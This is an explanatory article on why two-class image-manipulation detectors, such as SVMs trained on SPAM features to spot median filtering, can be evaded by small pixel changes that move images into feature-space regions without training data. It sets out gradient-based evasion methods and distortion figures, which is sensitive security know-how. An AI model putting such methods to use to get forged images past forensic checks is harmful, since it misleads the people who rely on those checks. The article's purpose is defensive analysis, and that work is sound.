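# Why two-class classifiers are easy to evade: unexplored regions of feature space

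## What an image detector learns and what an attacker wants

A two-class classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two categories after being trained on labelled examples of both. Spam filters, malware scanners and many image forensics tools work this way. Image forensics tries to establish a digital image's history from traces in its pixels. One of its basic tasks is manipulation detection, which means deciding whether an image came straight from a camera (a pristine image) or was edited, forged or generated (a manipulated one). Detectors for this task can reach near-perfect scores on test images in the laboratory, but they are easy to evade. An attacker can often get a manipulated image labelled "pristine" by changing its pixels very slightly. One explanation is that a two-class classifier has to label even inputs that resemble no training example, and an attacker may be able to alter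 an image so that it becomes one of those inputs.

The example throughout is a detector for median filtering, one of three manipulations for which Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) built detectors in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small square around it, here 3×3 pixels. This smooths the image a little and does limited visible damage. Forgers can use it to wipe out the traces of other edits. *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* (Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2023) lists it with JPEG compression among the simple "laundering" operations that need little or no knowledge of the detector.

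Barni and his co-authors took 7,997 uncompressed photographs from RAISE-8K, a collection made for forensic research, and reduced them to 1072×770 pixels. Each unfiltered photograph served as a pristine example and its filtered copy as a manipulated one. They used 5,000 photographs for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,997 for testing.

### From image to feature vector

A fixed procedure first converts the image into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and the detector works on this vector instead of the image itself. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in the feature space. Two images with similar statistics lie close together in that space, even if one shows a beach and the other a church.

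The numbers in this case are SPAM features, short for "subtractive pixel adjacency matrix" and unrelated to junk email. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) designed them in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* to detect messages hidden in images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and the features describe this pattern using the differences between neighbours. An 8-bit greyscale image allows only 511 differences, from −255 to 255, but 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of values, some of which (such as pure black next to pure white) hardly ever occur. Keeping only the differences loses little information, because Pevný and colleagues found on about 10,700 images that the difference between two neighbours depends very little on how bright the pixels are.

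In the version that Barni and colleagues used, the computation goes like this. Subtract from each pixel its right-hand neighbour,

$$D_{i,j} = I_{i,j} - I_{i,j+1},$$

and do the same in the other seven directions. Truncate the differences at 3 either way, which leaves seven possible values. Then move along each direction and record how often each run of three successive differences occurs. Four pixels in a row with the values 120, 121, 121 and 119 give the differences −1, 0 and 2, and so add one to the count for that triple. There are 7³ = 343 triples. Averaging over the four horizontal and vertical directions gives one table of 343 numbers, the four diagonal directions give another, and together they make a vector of 686. (SPAM is really a family of such recipes; Lorch and colleagues use one that yields 50 numbers.)

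A median filter changes these counts because two adjacent 3×3 windows share six of their nine pixels, so their medians are often equal or nearly equal. Filtering therefore shifts the counts towards triples of small differences, which moves the image's point in feature space.

Converting an image to a feature vector discards much of the information in the image. Many different images can share one vector, and an arbitrary list of 686 numbers need not correspond to any image. This makes the attack harder, because an attacker who has found a desirable position in feature space must still find pixels that produce it. Lorch and colleagues note that keeping the change to the pixels small is then harder than when the attacker can convert features back into an image.

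### From feature vector to score

The second half of the detector turns the vector $x$ into a single number, the score $f(x)$. Barni and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), whose score has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\alpha_i\,K(x_i, x) + b, \qquad K(x_i, x) = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2\right).$$

The sum runs over the $n$ training images. The label $y_i$ is +1 if training image $i$ is pristine and −1 if it is manipulated. $K$ is the kernel, which measures the similarity between two vectors. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel used here equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. Many of the weights may be zero, and the images with positive weights are the support vectors that give the method its name. Pristine training images therefore raise the score and manipulated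 ones lower it, with those nearest the image being scored counting most.

The detector classifies an image as pristine if its score $f(x)$ is positive and as manipulated if it is negative. The points where $f(x) = 0$ form the decision boundary, and those where $f(x) > 0$ form the acceptance region. Papers on spam and malware often use the opposite sign, with positive scores for malicious inputs.

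The designer must still choose two settings, $\gamma$ and $C$. The first sets how far the influence of a training image reaches. A large $\gamma$ lets the boundary follow the training data closely, but it may then fit accidental details of that data. The second is an upper limit on the weights, and a large $C$ puts classifying every training image correctly ahead of keeping a wide gap between the classes. Barni and colleagues tried a grid of values for both and kept the pair with the lowest average of two error rates, missed detections (manipulated images labelled pristine) and false alarms (pristine images labelled manipulated). They made this choice using only camera photographs and their processed copies.

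The resulting detector had an AUC of 1, the best possible value, for median filtering. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pristine image scores higher than a randomly chosen manipulated one.

A neural network instead computes its score by passing the input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training sets all the weights. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, can start from the pixels, so training also shapes the features. Lorch and colleagues observe that such learned features increasingly replace hand-made ones. Barni and colleagues trained a convolutional network for comparison. It scored patches of 128×128 pixels and combined the patch scores into one for the whole image, with an AUC of 0.98 for median filtering. Its output runs from 0 for original to 1 for manipulated, so one has to flip and shift it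 to match the convention above. Both kinds of detector give every possible input a score, and the threshold divides the whole space into two parts.

### The attacker

An AUC of 1 measures a detector's performance on images from the same source as the training images. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) pointed out that ordinary performance tests assume the data in use follow the same distribution as the data collected during design. An attacker who adapts the inputs breaks this assumption. Biggio and colleagues proposed specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before measuring anything, and Barni and colleagues describe their attacker under the same three headings.

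The attacker has a manipulated image and wants the detector to label it "pristine", which is a missed detection. Someone might also want a genuine photograph to be labelled manipulated, but Barni and colleagues do not consider that case. This matters because a defender who needs to prevent only missed detections can concentrate on guarding the acceptance region.

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the whole trained detector, including the features and every weight. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the type of classifier but not the training data or the trained weights. Such an attacker can gather similar images, perhaps submit them to the real detector to obtain labels, train a substitute, and attack the substitute in the hope that images that evade it will also evade the real detector. Biggio and Roli (2017) call these two settings white-box and grey-box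 in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field. They add that even a so-called black-box attacker knows something, because anyone attacking an image network can assume that its inputs are pixels.

Researchers assume the attacker has perfect knowledge because this gives the worst case, although the assumption may sound unrealistic. In Barni and colleagues' description, such an attacker "plays the last move" because they already know any countermeasure the analyst has adopted. The analyst can then only choose a detector that is harder to attack by construction.

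The attacker can change the input at test time, after training has ended. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) But a malicious program must still run after the change, and a doctored photograph must still look like the picture the forger wants people to see. The photograph's pixel values must also be whole numbers, and Lorch and colleagues warn that naive rounding often interferes with a finely tuned change.

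Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in conference proceedings in 2013, put the attack in the form of an optimisation problem. With the sign turned round to suit the image detector, the attacker starts from a manipulated example $x_0$ and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max},$$

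where $d$ measures the size of the change and $d_{\max}$ is the most the attacker can afford. The usual method is gradient ascent: find the direction in which the score rises fastest, take a small step, and repeat. An attacker could stop just across the boundary, but Biggio and colleagues note that a slight adjustment of the threshold would then undo the attack. It is safer to push further in. The extra distance is the safety margin, and it costs additional change.

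### Why distortion is the measure

Barni and colleagues state that a targeted attack with perfect knowledge always ends in the acceptance region. In their experiments, all 100 attacked median-filtered images got past both the two-class SVM and a one-and-a-half-class classifier, which adds one-class classifiers (trained on one class only) to the two-class one. The two detectors are therefore equally bad if judged only by how often the attack succeeds.

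They differ in how much the attack had to change the image. The standard measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change in pixel value. It was 0.22 for the two-class detector and 0.60 for the other. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, changing 22% of the pixels by one level each gives an MSE of 0.22. The attack changed about 15% of the pixels on average, so some moved by more than one level. Another common measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of $N$ pixels it equals $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$, or about 426 for an MSE of 0.22 at 1072×770 pixels. The L2 distance grows with the size of the image and the MSE does not, so comparing figures from different papers requires some care.

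These changes are very small. Even an MSE of 0.60 corresponds to a typical change of about three quarters of a brightness level, which anyone is very unlikely to notice by eye. According to Lorch and colleagues, a higher MSE gives the defender a better chance of spotting the attack, and that chance may well depend on an additional statistical test.

The direction of the change also matters a great deal, not just the amount. Barni and colleagues added random noise to the test images of their resizing detector, and at an MSE of roughly 0.3 its accuracy was still 87%. The deliberate attack on the same detector got all 100 images through with an average MSE of 0.10.

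Any such number measures what one particular attack needed, which may be well above the minimum. Lorch and colleagues later built an attack on SPAM-based detectors that produces less distortion than the one Barni and colleagues used. The number also depends on the safety margin, which Barni and colleagues set to zero, so their attack stopped as soon as the image crossed the boundary. One can also measure how many attacks succeed as $d_{\max}$ increases, as Biggio and colleagues do. A more secure detector loses accuracy more slowly.

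### The claim and its origin

A detector trained on camera originals and median-filtered photographs will still assign one of those two labels to a line drawing or a cartoon, even though neither class contains anything of the kind. Barni and colleagues expect "a kind of random decision", one that depends on how the boundary fitted to the photographs happens to extend into parts of the space where there were no examples. This may do no harm in normal use, since presumably nobody submits such images. The central claim is that an attacker can exploit it. The acceptance region includes unexplored regions, where training examples of both classes are absent or very rare, and moving a manipulated image into one of these can take less distortion than making it resemble a real pristine image.

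The claim is about positions in feature space, but the attacker wants to keep changes to the pixels small. A small change in one space can be a large change in the other, so low distortion by itself does not show that an attack ended in an unexplored region.

The idea came to image forensics from computer security. Biggio and Roli trace attacks on learned classifiers back to work on spam filters in 2004. The remark about empty regions appears in a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, who tested their attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, though they describe these regions as a problem for the attacker. Gradient steps may lead to a region where the training data barely constrain the score, so an attacker who has only a substitute detector cannot be confident that the real one will give the same label there. To address this, Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulls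 the sample towards known legitimate files.

Two years later, the focus had shifted to defense. In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) proposed a combination of classifiers that encloses the legitimate samples more tightly, and tested it on spam and malware. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, at the University of Siena, then applied both the design and the reasoning behind it to images.

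## How classifiers label regions without training data

Training aims to reduce a classifier's errors on typical images, so it provides almost no basis for choosing a label where images hardly ever fall. Biggio and colleagues based an argument about risk on this observation in their 2015 paper on one-and-a-half-class classifiers. If the training data do not determine the label of an empty region, the classifier's mathematical form does, and linear classifiers, neural networks and RBF-kernel SVMs differ in how they label such regions.

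### The risk argument

Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability distribution of feature vectors $x$ and their true labels $y$ in ordinary use. The loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ is 1 if the sign of the score disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big],$$

which is the probability of an error on the next image.

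If one image in a million falls in a region of feature space, switching the label of the whole region changes the risk by at most one in a million. This holds however large the region is, because the risk weights each part of the space by how often images fall there.

A training algorithm has only a finite sample, not $p$ itself. The median-filtering detector was trained on 5,000 photographs and their 5,000 filtered copies. An error on one of these 10,000 vectors adds 0.01 percentage points to the training error, but the label given to a region that contains none of them has no effect on it. Two detectors that differ only in such empty regions therefore have the same training error. Testing them on images from the same collection would hardly reveal the difference either, since those images rarely fall in the empty regions. Training produces one detector or the other depending on the form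 of the score function and on any built-in bias toward simple functions, such as the SVM's bias toward a wide gap between the classes.

An attacker changes where the manipulated images fall. Write $a(x)$ for the altered version of $x$. The risk then rises between training and use by

$$R_{\text{ts}}(f) - R_{\text{tr}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\big[\ell(y, f(a(x))) - \ell(y, f(x))\big].$$

Biggio and colleagues assume that legitimate data stay unchanged, so $a(x) = x$ for every pristine image. The losses before and after the attack then cancel for that class, and the increase in risk equals the increase in missed detections as a share of all images. If half the images are manipulated and the attacker gets them all past a detector that previously made no errors, the risk rises from 0 to 0.5. The labels a classifier gives to regions without training data have no effect on its training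 error, but they can account for all of this increase.

They propose labeling as malicious any region where $p(x)$ is close to zero. This causes few false alarms, because few legitimate inputs fall there, and it shrinks the space in which an attack can succeed. In their one-dimensional example, a boundary at zero separates the two classes perfectly before the attack. The attack pushes the malicious distribution across this boundary. The best boundary then lies further into the legitimate region, where it causes slightly more false alarms but prevents many evasions. They assume only that malicious data may appear anywhere in the feature space, and don't try to predict the attacker's route. They expect the problem to matter most when there are many features, since the near-empty regions that a classifier labels legitimate may then be much wider.

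This remedy relies heavily on the assumption that pristine data do not change. A new phone with unfamiliar noise reduction could produce genuine photographs whose features lie outside the regions covered by the training images, and a detector built on this remedy would flag them as manipulated.

The argument does not show that an ordinary classifier labels the empty regions pristine, since the training error would be just as low if it labelled them manipulated. It also does not show that these regions lie close to the manipulated images, as an attacker with a limited distortion budget needs them to.

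### Open space risk

Computer vision researchers faced the same problem without an attacker. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) considers a biologist who wants to recognise a single species of fish. The camera will also record many other things, and nobody can collect training examples of them all. In "open set" recognition, inputs may belong to classes absent from training, and a good classifier should be able to reject such inputs.

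Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known data "open space" and measure how much of it a classifier claims for the class of interest. Let $g(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognises that class, which here means where it labels an image pristine, and $g(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $S_O$ be a large ball containing all the pristine training examples together with the open space $O$. The open space risk is

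$$R_O = \frac{\int_O g(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} g(x)\,dx},$$

the fraction of the acceptance region, by volume, that lies in open space. To make "far" precise, Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, remove a ball of some radius $r$ around each positive training example and call the rest of $S_O$ open space.

Suppose there is one feature and one pristine training example, at 0, and let $r = 1$. If the ball $S_O$ runs from −10 to 10, a detector that accepts everything above −2 accepts a stretch of length 12 inside it. Only the stretch from −1 to 1, of length 2, is near the example, so the open space risk is 10/12, or 0.83. If $S_O$ runs from −100 to 100 instead, the risk is 100/102, or 0.98. The risk of an unbounded acceptance region thus depends on an arbitrary choice of ball, and in this example it approaches 1 as the ball grows. If the detector accepts only the stretch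 from −2 to 2, the risk is 0.5 for either ball.

Far from the data, there is no reason to think one label more probable than another, so Scheirer and colleagues would like to treat all labels as equally likely at every point. But no probability distribution can be constant over an infinite space, so they use volume relative to the ball instead. They present the formula as one possibility among several and note that it omits the cost of errors and the frequency of the classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call it a qualitative description because nothing is known during training about the classes that will appear later.

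Open set recognition looks for a classifier that minimises $R_O + \lambda R_E$, where $R_O$ penalises labelling regions without training data as pristine, $R_E$ is the error on the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Ordinary training does not include the $R_O$ penalty.

Volume is an awkward measure of security, however, because attackers look for the nearest acceptable point rather than picking points at random by volume. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. With 686 features and one pristine training example, a ball-shaped acceptance region whose radius is 1% larger than $r$ has about 920 times the volume of the ball of radius $r$. Its open space risk is therefore 99.9%, but an attacker gains very little from the extra 1%. A small region of wrongly labelled space beside the manipulated images helps an attacker more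 than a large one far away.

### Linear classifiers

The simplest score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The boundary is a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the classifier labels everything on one side of it pristine. The acceptance region is therefore an unbounded half-space. Moving a distance $t$ in the direction of $w$ raises the score by $t\lVert w \rVert$, and moving at right angles to $w$ does not change it.

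Scheirer and colleagues describe a classifier that uses a plane to separate dogs from frogs and birds. It labels a raccoon on the dogs' side of the plane as a dog, however far the raccoon lies from any dog in the training set, because the classifier has no boundary on the far side of the dogs.

An attacker can exploit regions without training data when the manipulated image lies far from the training examples. In a two-dimensional example, pristine training images lie near (1, 0), manipulated ones lie near (−1, 0), and the boundary is at zero on the first axis. A manipulated image at (−1, 10) only has to move 1 unit to reach the boundary at (0, 10), where there are no examples of either class. If the detector accepted only points within 1 unit of (1, 0), the same image would have to move about 9.2 units. A manipulated image at (−1, 0) would have to move 1 unit with either detector. Enclosing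 the pristine class therefore makes evasion much harder for some manipulated images than for others.

A few modifications to a linear classifier still leave the positive region unbounded. Scheirer and colleagues add a second plane behind the positive class, parallel to the first, but the slab between the planes still extends forever in the remaining directions. Bendale and Boult point out that refusing to decide close to the plane does not control open space risk. Most of the open space lies far from the plane, where a linear classifier's scores are largest. Scheirer and colleagues also note that a one-class SVM with a linear score accepts a half-space, so training on one class does not guarantee a bounded region.

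Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have a related weakness. A decision tree divides the feature space into cells by comparing features with thresholds, and the outermost cells extend outward without limit. Feng, Pasquali and colleagues (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, note that when the forest is used to measure similarity, all points in such a cell may have exactly the same similarity to the training examples.

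### ReLU networks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each input to the network activates some units and not others. These activation patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every output of the network is a linear function plus a constant.

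Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what follows far from the data. Start at the origin and travel outwards along a straight line through a point $x$. A straight line that has left a convex region cannot enter it again. As there are finitely many regions, the line must reach a last one and stay there. From then on the difference between the outputs for the two classes is

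$$f(tx) = t\,(v \cdot x) + c,$$

where $t$ is the distance travelled in multiples of $x$, and $v$ and $c$ are constants of that last region. Unless $v \cdot x$ is exactly zero, the difference grows without limit in one direction or the other.

Networks usually convert this difference into a confidence with the softmax function. With two classes, the confidence in the pristine class is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$. If $v \cdot x = 0.5$ and $c = -2$, this confidence is 0.5 at $t = 4$, about 0.95 at $t = 10$ and 0.9997 at $t = 20$. The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers any number of classes. For almost every $x$, the confidence in one class approaches 1 as $t$ grows, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. They consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine that it would fail in a normally trained network.

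The result rules out rejecting low-confidence inputs as a remedy, because the network's confidence is usually very high far from the data. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant before computing the confidence, only moves the rise in confidence farther from the data.

The theorem does not determine which class receives the high confidence. For example, two ReLUs can compute $f(x) = 1 - |x|$, which is positive only between −1 and 1. If a detector uses this score and treats positive values as "pristine", its confidence rises with distance from the data, but it labels all distant points "manipulated", which suits the defender. Extreme confidence far from the data is a security problem only in directions where it favours the pristine class, although an attacker needs just one such direction within reach.

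#### Images have a limited range

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, every image with $d$ pixel values lies in the box $[0,1]^d$, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, and they ran experiments to see how much of the effect remains inside the box.

Hein and colleagues trained networks on four standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and two sets of everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They then multiplied each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise by the smallest factor, at least 1, that gave a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 on MNIST to 28.1 on SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so they projected them back into the valid range of pixel values. Between 98.7% and 99.9%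 of the projected images still received a confidence above 95%.

Another of their tests is closer to what an attacker does. They made blurred noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random. Average confidence on these images was moderate, from 0.46 for the MNIST network to 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then searched near each image for the one with the highest confidence, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3, and the average rose to 1.000 for all four networks. The resulting images still looked nothing like digits or objects. A classifier can therefore be only moderately confident on random points far from the training data, yet highly confident at other points close to almost every one of them. However, the searches aimed for high confidence in any class, whereas a forger needs one particular class, and the networks chose among 10 or 100 classes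 of objects rather than between pristine and manipulated images.

#### Evidence on both sides

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tests binary classifiers, and its results agree with the theorem. All the fully connected ReLU networks it compared gave extreme probabilities for inputs unlike the training data, and their uncertainty on such inputs stayed low or at zero however many training examples they had. Two nonparametric Bayesian models, which keep a range of possible explanations of the data instead of one fitted function, gave probabilities of around 0.5 for these inputs.

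*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports nearly the opposite pattern. As inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a detector trained with softmax on equal numbers of pristine and manipulated images, that guess would be 50% for each class. With three pristine images for every manipulated one, it would be 75% pristine, so a detector that behaved this way would label unfamiliar images pristine by default.

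The two findings can both be true, because Hein and colleagues proved what happens in the limit of unlimited distance, while the 2023 paper describes a frequent tendency that has exceptions. Neither necessarily applies to every architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only ReLU. It also reports that a measured network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side and keeps growing on the other. The safest course for a particular detector is therefore to measure its scores in the regions that an attacker can reach.

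### SVMs with an RBF kernel

The SVM in the median-filtering detector behaves differently far from its training data. Its score is a sum of kernel terms $y_i\,\alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2}$ plus a constant $b$, and each term shrinks rapidly with distance. For $\gamma = 1$, the kernel is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.018 at a distance of 2 and about $10^{-11}$ at a distance of 5. Far from all the training examples, the sum approaches zero and the score approaches $b$, so $b$ alone determines the label there.

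*Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) shows that the region an RBF-kernel SVM labels positive is guaranteed to be bounded if and only if the bias term $b$ is negative. Beyond some distance from the support vectors, every point's score has the same sign as $b$, so the positive region is bounded if $b < 0$ and unbounded if $b > 0$. If $b = 0$, the score approaches zero from above or below depending on the training data, so the region may be unbounded. The same reasoning holds for any kernel that depends only on distance and falls to zero as distance grows.

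SPAM features are frequencies, so they too lie in a bounded space. Whether a point in that space is far from the training data depends on the width of the kernel, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. When $\gamma$ is large, the kernel is narrow, and even a modest gap between training images can be wide enough that $b$ determines the label.

Hein and colleagues proved a related result for RBF networks, which they use as a contrast to ReLU. Far from the data, the confidence of such a network comes close to $1/M$ for each of $M$ classes. It is within $\epsilon$ of that value once the distance $r_{\min}$ to the nearest training example satisfies

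$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + M\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With $\gamma = 1$, $A = 3$, two classes and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the distance is about 1.9. Hein and colleagues regard this as desirable behaviour, but their network has no constant $b$. Adding one tips the balance in all distant space towards the same class. Even without it, a detector that must always answer will turn a confidence of 0.501 into a firm label.

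### A worked example

A very small SVM shows how much the sign of $b$ can matter to an attacker. In this example, $\gamma = 1$, all the training points are at least 5 apart, and the margin is hard, meaning that the SVM must classify every training point correctly with a score of absolute value at least 1. The kernel is therefore narrow compared with the gaps between points. Keerthi and Lin analysed the effects of this extreme, among others, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*.

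At that spacing the training points have practically no influence on one another. The score at training point $i$ is just its own term plus the constant, $y_i\alpha_i + b$. Every point ends up as a support vector with a score of exactly $y_i$, which is +1 for a pristine point and −1 for a manipulated one. So

$$y_i\alpha_i + b = y_i, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - y_i b.$$

SVM training also requires the weights of the two classes to balance, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Multiplying the expression for $\alpha_i$ by $y_i$ and adding over all $n$ points gives $\sum_i y_i - nb = 0$, and hence

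$$b = \frac{n_{\text{pristine}} - n_{\text{manipulated}}}{n}.$$

This is the average of the labels, which is also the constant guess that minimizes squared error. The SVM is therefore a simple case of the pattern in the 2023 paper on extrapolation.

Take three pristine points and one manipulated point. Then $b = 0.5$, each pristine point has weight 0.5, and the manipulated point has weight 1.5. All of the empty space has a score of about 0.5 and counts as pristine. The attacker starts at the manipulated point, where the score is −1. After moving a distance $s$ away, with the other points still too distant to matter, the score is

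$$-1.5\,e^{-s^2} + 0.5,$$

which reaches zero when $e^{-s^2} = 1/3$, at $s = \sqrt{\ln 3} \approx 1.05$. The direction is irrelevant. The attacker can move straight away from every pristine example and still escape, at a point that resembles no pristine image in the training set. A new manipulated image that happens to fall in the empty space needs no attack at all.

With one pristine point and three manipulated ones, the signs reverse. The bias is $b = -0.5$, the pristine point has weight 1.5, and the classifier labels empty space as manipulated. The acceptance region is a ball of radius 1.05 around the pristine point. A manipulated point 5 units away must move toward the pristine point by 5 − 1.05 = 3.95 units to enter this region, nearly four times as far as before.

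Both detectors are two-class classifiers with the same kernel and the same $\gamma$, and neither makes an error on its training data. They differ only in which class they assign to the empty space. If there is one point of each class and the two are 5 apart, then $b = 0$ and the boundary is the plane halfway between them. The acceptance region is then a half-space, as with a linear classifier, and the manipulated point must move 2.5 to reach the boundary.

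Raising the score threshold can also move the empty space to the manipulated side, without retraining. Suppose the detector with three pristine points requires a score above 0.6 instead of above 0. The pristine training points score 1 and still pass, and the manipulated one still fails, but the empty space scores 0.5 and now counts as manipulated. Around each pristine point the score is $0.5\,e^{-s^2} + 0.5$, which exceeds 0.6 within a distance of about 1.27. A manipulated point 5 units from the nearest pristine one must therefore move 3.73 units to pass, instead of 1.05. However, a new genuine photograph, which used to pass anywhere in the empty space, must now also land within 1.27 units of a pristine example. With only three such examples, many new photographs would fail.

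The distances in this example are in feature space, and its four points cannot represent 10,000 photographs. Filtered copies may lie close to their originals, and then the simple formula for $b$ does not hold.

### Which side gets the empty space

Real data follow the formula at least roughly. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained SVMs on 22 data sets with several classes each and recorded how often $b$ was negative. On average, it was negative in 98.5% of cases when a classifier separated one class from all the others together, and in 50.3% when it separated one class from one other (ranging from 26% to 69% between data sets). For classes of equal size, the formula from the worked example gives a clearly negative $b$ for one class against all the others (−0.33 with three classes and −0.83 with twelve). For one class against one other it gives zero, so the sign depends on small details of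 the data.

Their informal explanation is that the position of the negative examples matters as well as their number. Negative examples from many classes are likely to surround the positive ones, which helps to close the region around them. In a two-dimensional example with a ring-shaped class, no negative examples surrounded the ring when it was the positive class, so $b$ was positive and the region was unbounded.

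A detector trained on photographs and an equal number of median-filtered copies resembles the one-against-one case. Unless its designer checks the sign of $b$, regions far from the training data are therefore roughly equally likely to be given either label.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues observe that at least one class must have an unbounded region, because if one of the two regions is bounded, the other must contain the rest of the space. To limit missed detections, the unbounded class should be the manipulated one. A two-class SVM with $b < 0$ meets this requirement and a one-class SVM with a linear score does not, so having two classes is not in itself the weakness.

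A designer can also build the requirement that $b$ be negative into training. Mendes Júnior and colleagues add a term $\lambda b$ to the quantity the SVM minimises, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes $b$ down. This changes the balance condition from $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$ to $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = \lambda$, which gives the pristine points more total weight than the manipulated ones. When choosing the settings, they discard any classifier whose $b$ is not negative. In tests with classes absent from training but no attacker, their method ranked first on most measures, though two rival methods scored almost as well.

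A negative $b$ guarantees only that the acceptance region is bounded. The region may still include large gaps without training data between the pristine examples, or extend almost to the manipulated ones. If the feature space is itself bounded, an attacker cares more about the distance to the nearest point in the acceptance region than about whether the region is bounded. That distance depends on where the training examples of both classes lie.

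## How much data full coverage would need, and rival explanations of evasion

If attacks succeed because some regions contain no training examples, a designer could try to fill those regions. A simple count suggests that this is hopeless in 686 dimensions. The count overstates the difficulty, but closer analysis shows that some of the difficulty is real. Researchers have also proposed other explanations of evasion, which predict different results when a designer adds data or encloses the pristine class.

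### The covering count

Suppose that all the feature vectors of interest lie in a ball of radius $D$, and that coverage means having a training example within $D/2$ of every point in it. This is a loose standard, since $D/2$ is half the ball's radius. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $D/2$ has only $2^{-d}$ of the large ball's volume, so coverage takes at least $2^d$ examples. That is 1,024 examples in 10 dimensions and about $10^{206}$ for the 686 SPAM features, whereas the median-filtering detector had 10,000 training examples.

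Real feature vectors probably do not spread through all 686 dimensions. A smooth image has many runs of small pixel differences of every kind, so many of the counts rise and fall together. If the vectors vary in only $k$ independent directions, the bound drops to $2^k$. Ten thousand examples could then meet the standard for at most 13 directions, because $2^{13}$ is 8,192 and $2^{14}$ is 16,384.

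A classifier also does not need an example near every point. If a wide gap separates two classes, a few examples of each may be enough to place a flat boundary that correctly labels large regions containing no examples. And an attacker cannot reach most of the space, because the distortion is limited.

The minimum number of examples for this kind of coverage still grows exponentially, doubling with every independent direction in which inputs can vary. An attacker can add directions in which ordinary images hardly vary, and more ordinary photographs do little to cover those.

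### Sampling around low-dimensional data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) made this last point precise in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. (An adversarial example is an input altered for evasion.) They assume that the data of each class lie on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, or manifold, in $d$-dimensional space. A sheet of paper in a room has $k = 2$ and $d = 3$. The difference $d - k$, called the codimension, is the number of independent directions perpendicular to the surface. The attacker may start anywhere on the manifold and move by up to $\epsilon$, so a secure detector must correctly label every point within $\epsilon$ of the manifold. These points form a tube that has all $d$ dimensions, however thin it is.

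For a flat $k$-dimensional cube with sides of length $s$, the number $n$ of balls of radius 1 needed to cover the tube of radius 1 satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{d}{2}+1\right)}{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}\; s^k,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Take a flat square with sides of 20, as in their experiments. A grid of 225 examples puts every point of the square within 1 of an example, whatever $d$ is. Covering the tube takes at least $200d/\pi$ examples, which is about 43,700 for $d = 686$. With a ten-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1, 1,024 examples are enough for the cube itself, but the tube needs at least 15 billion. A detector can therefore do very well on ordinary test images while its training data leave almost all of the tube uncovered.

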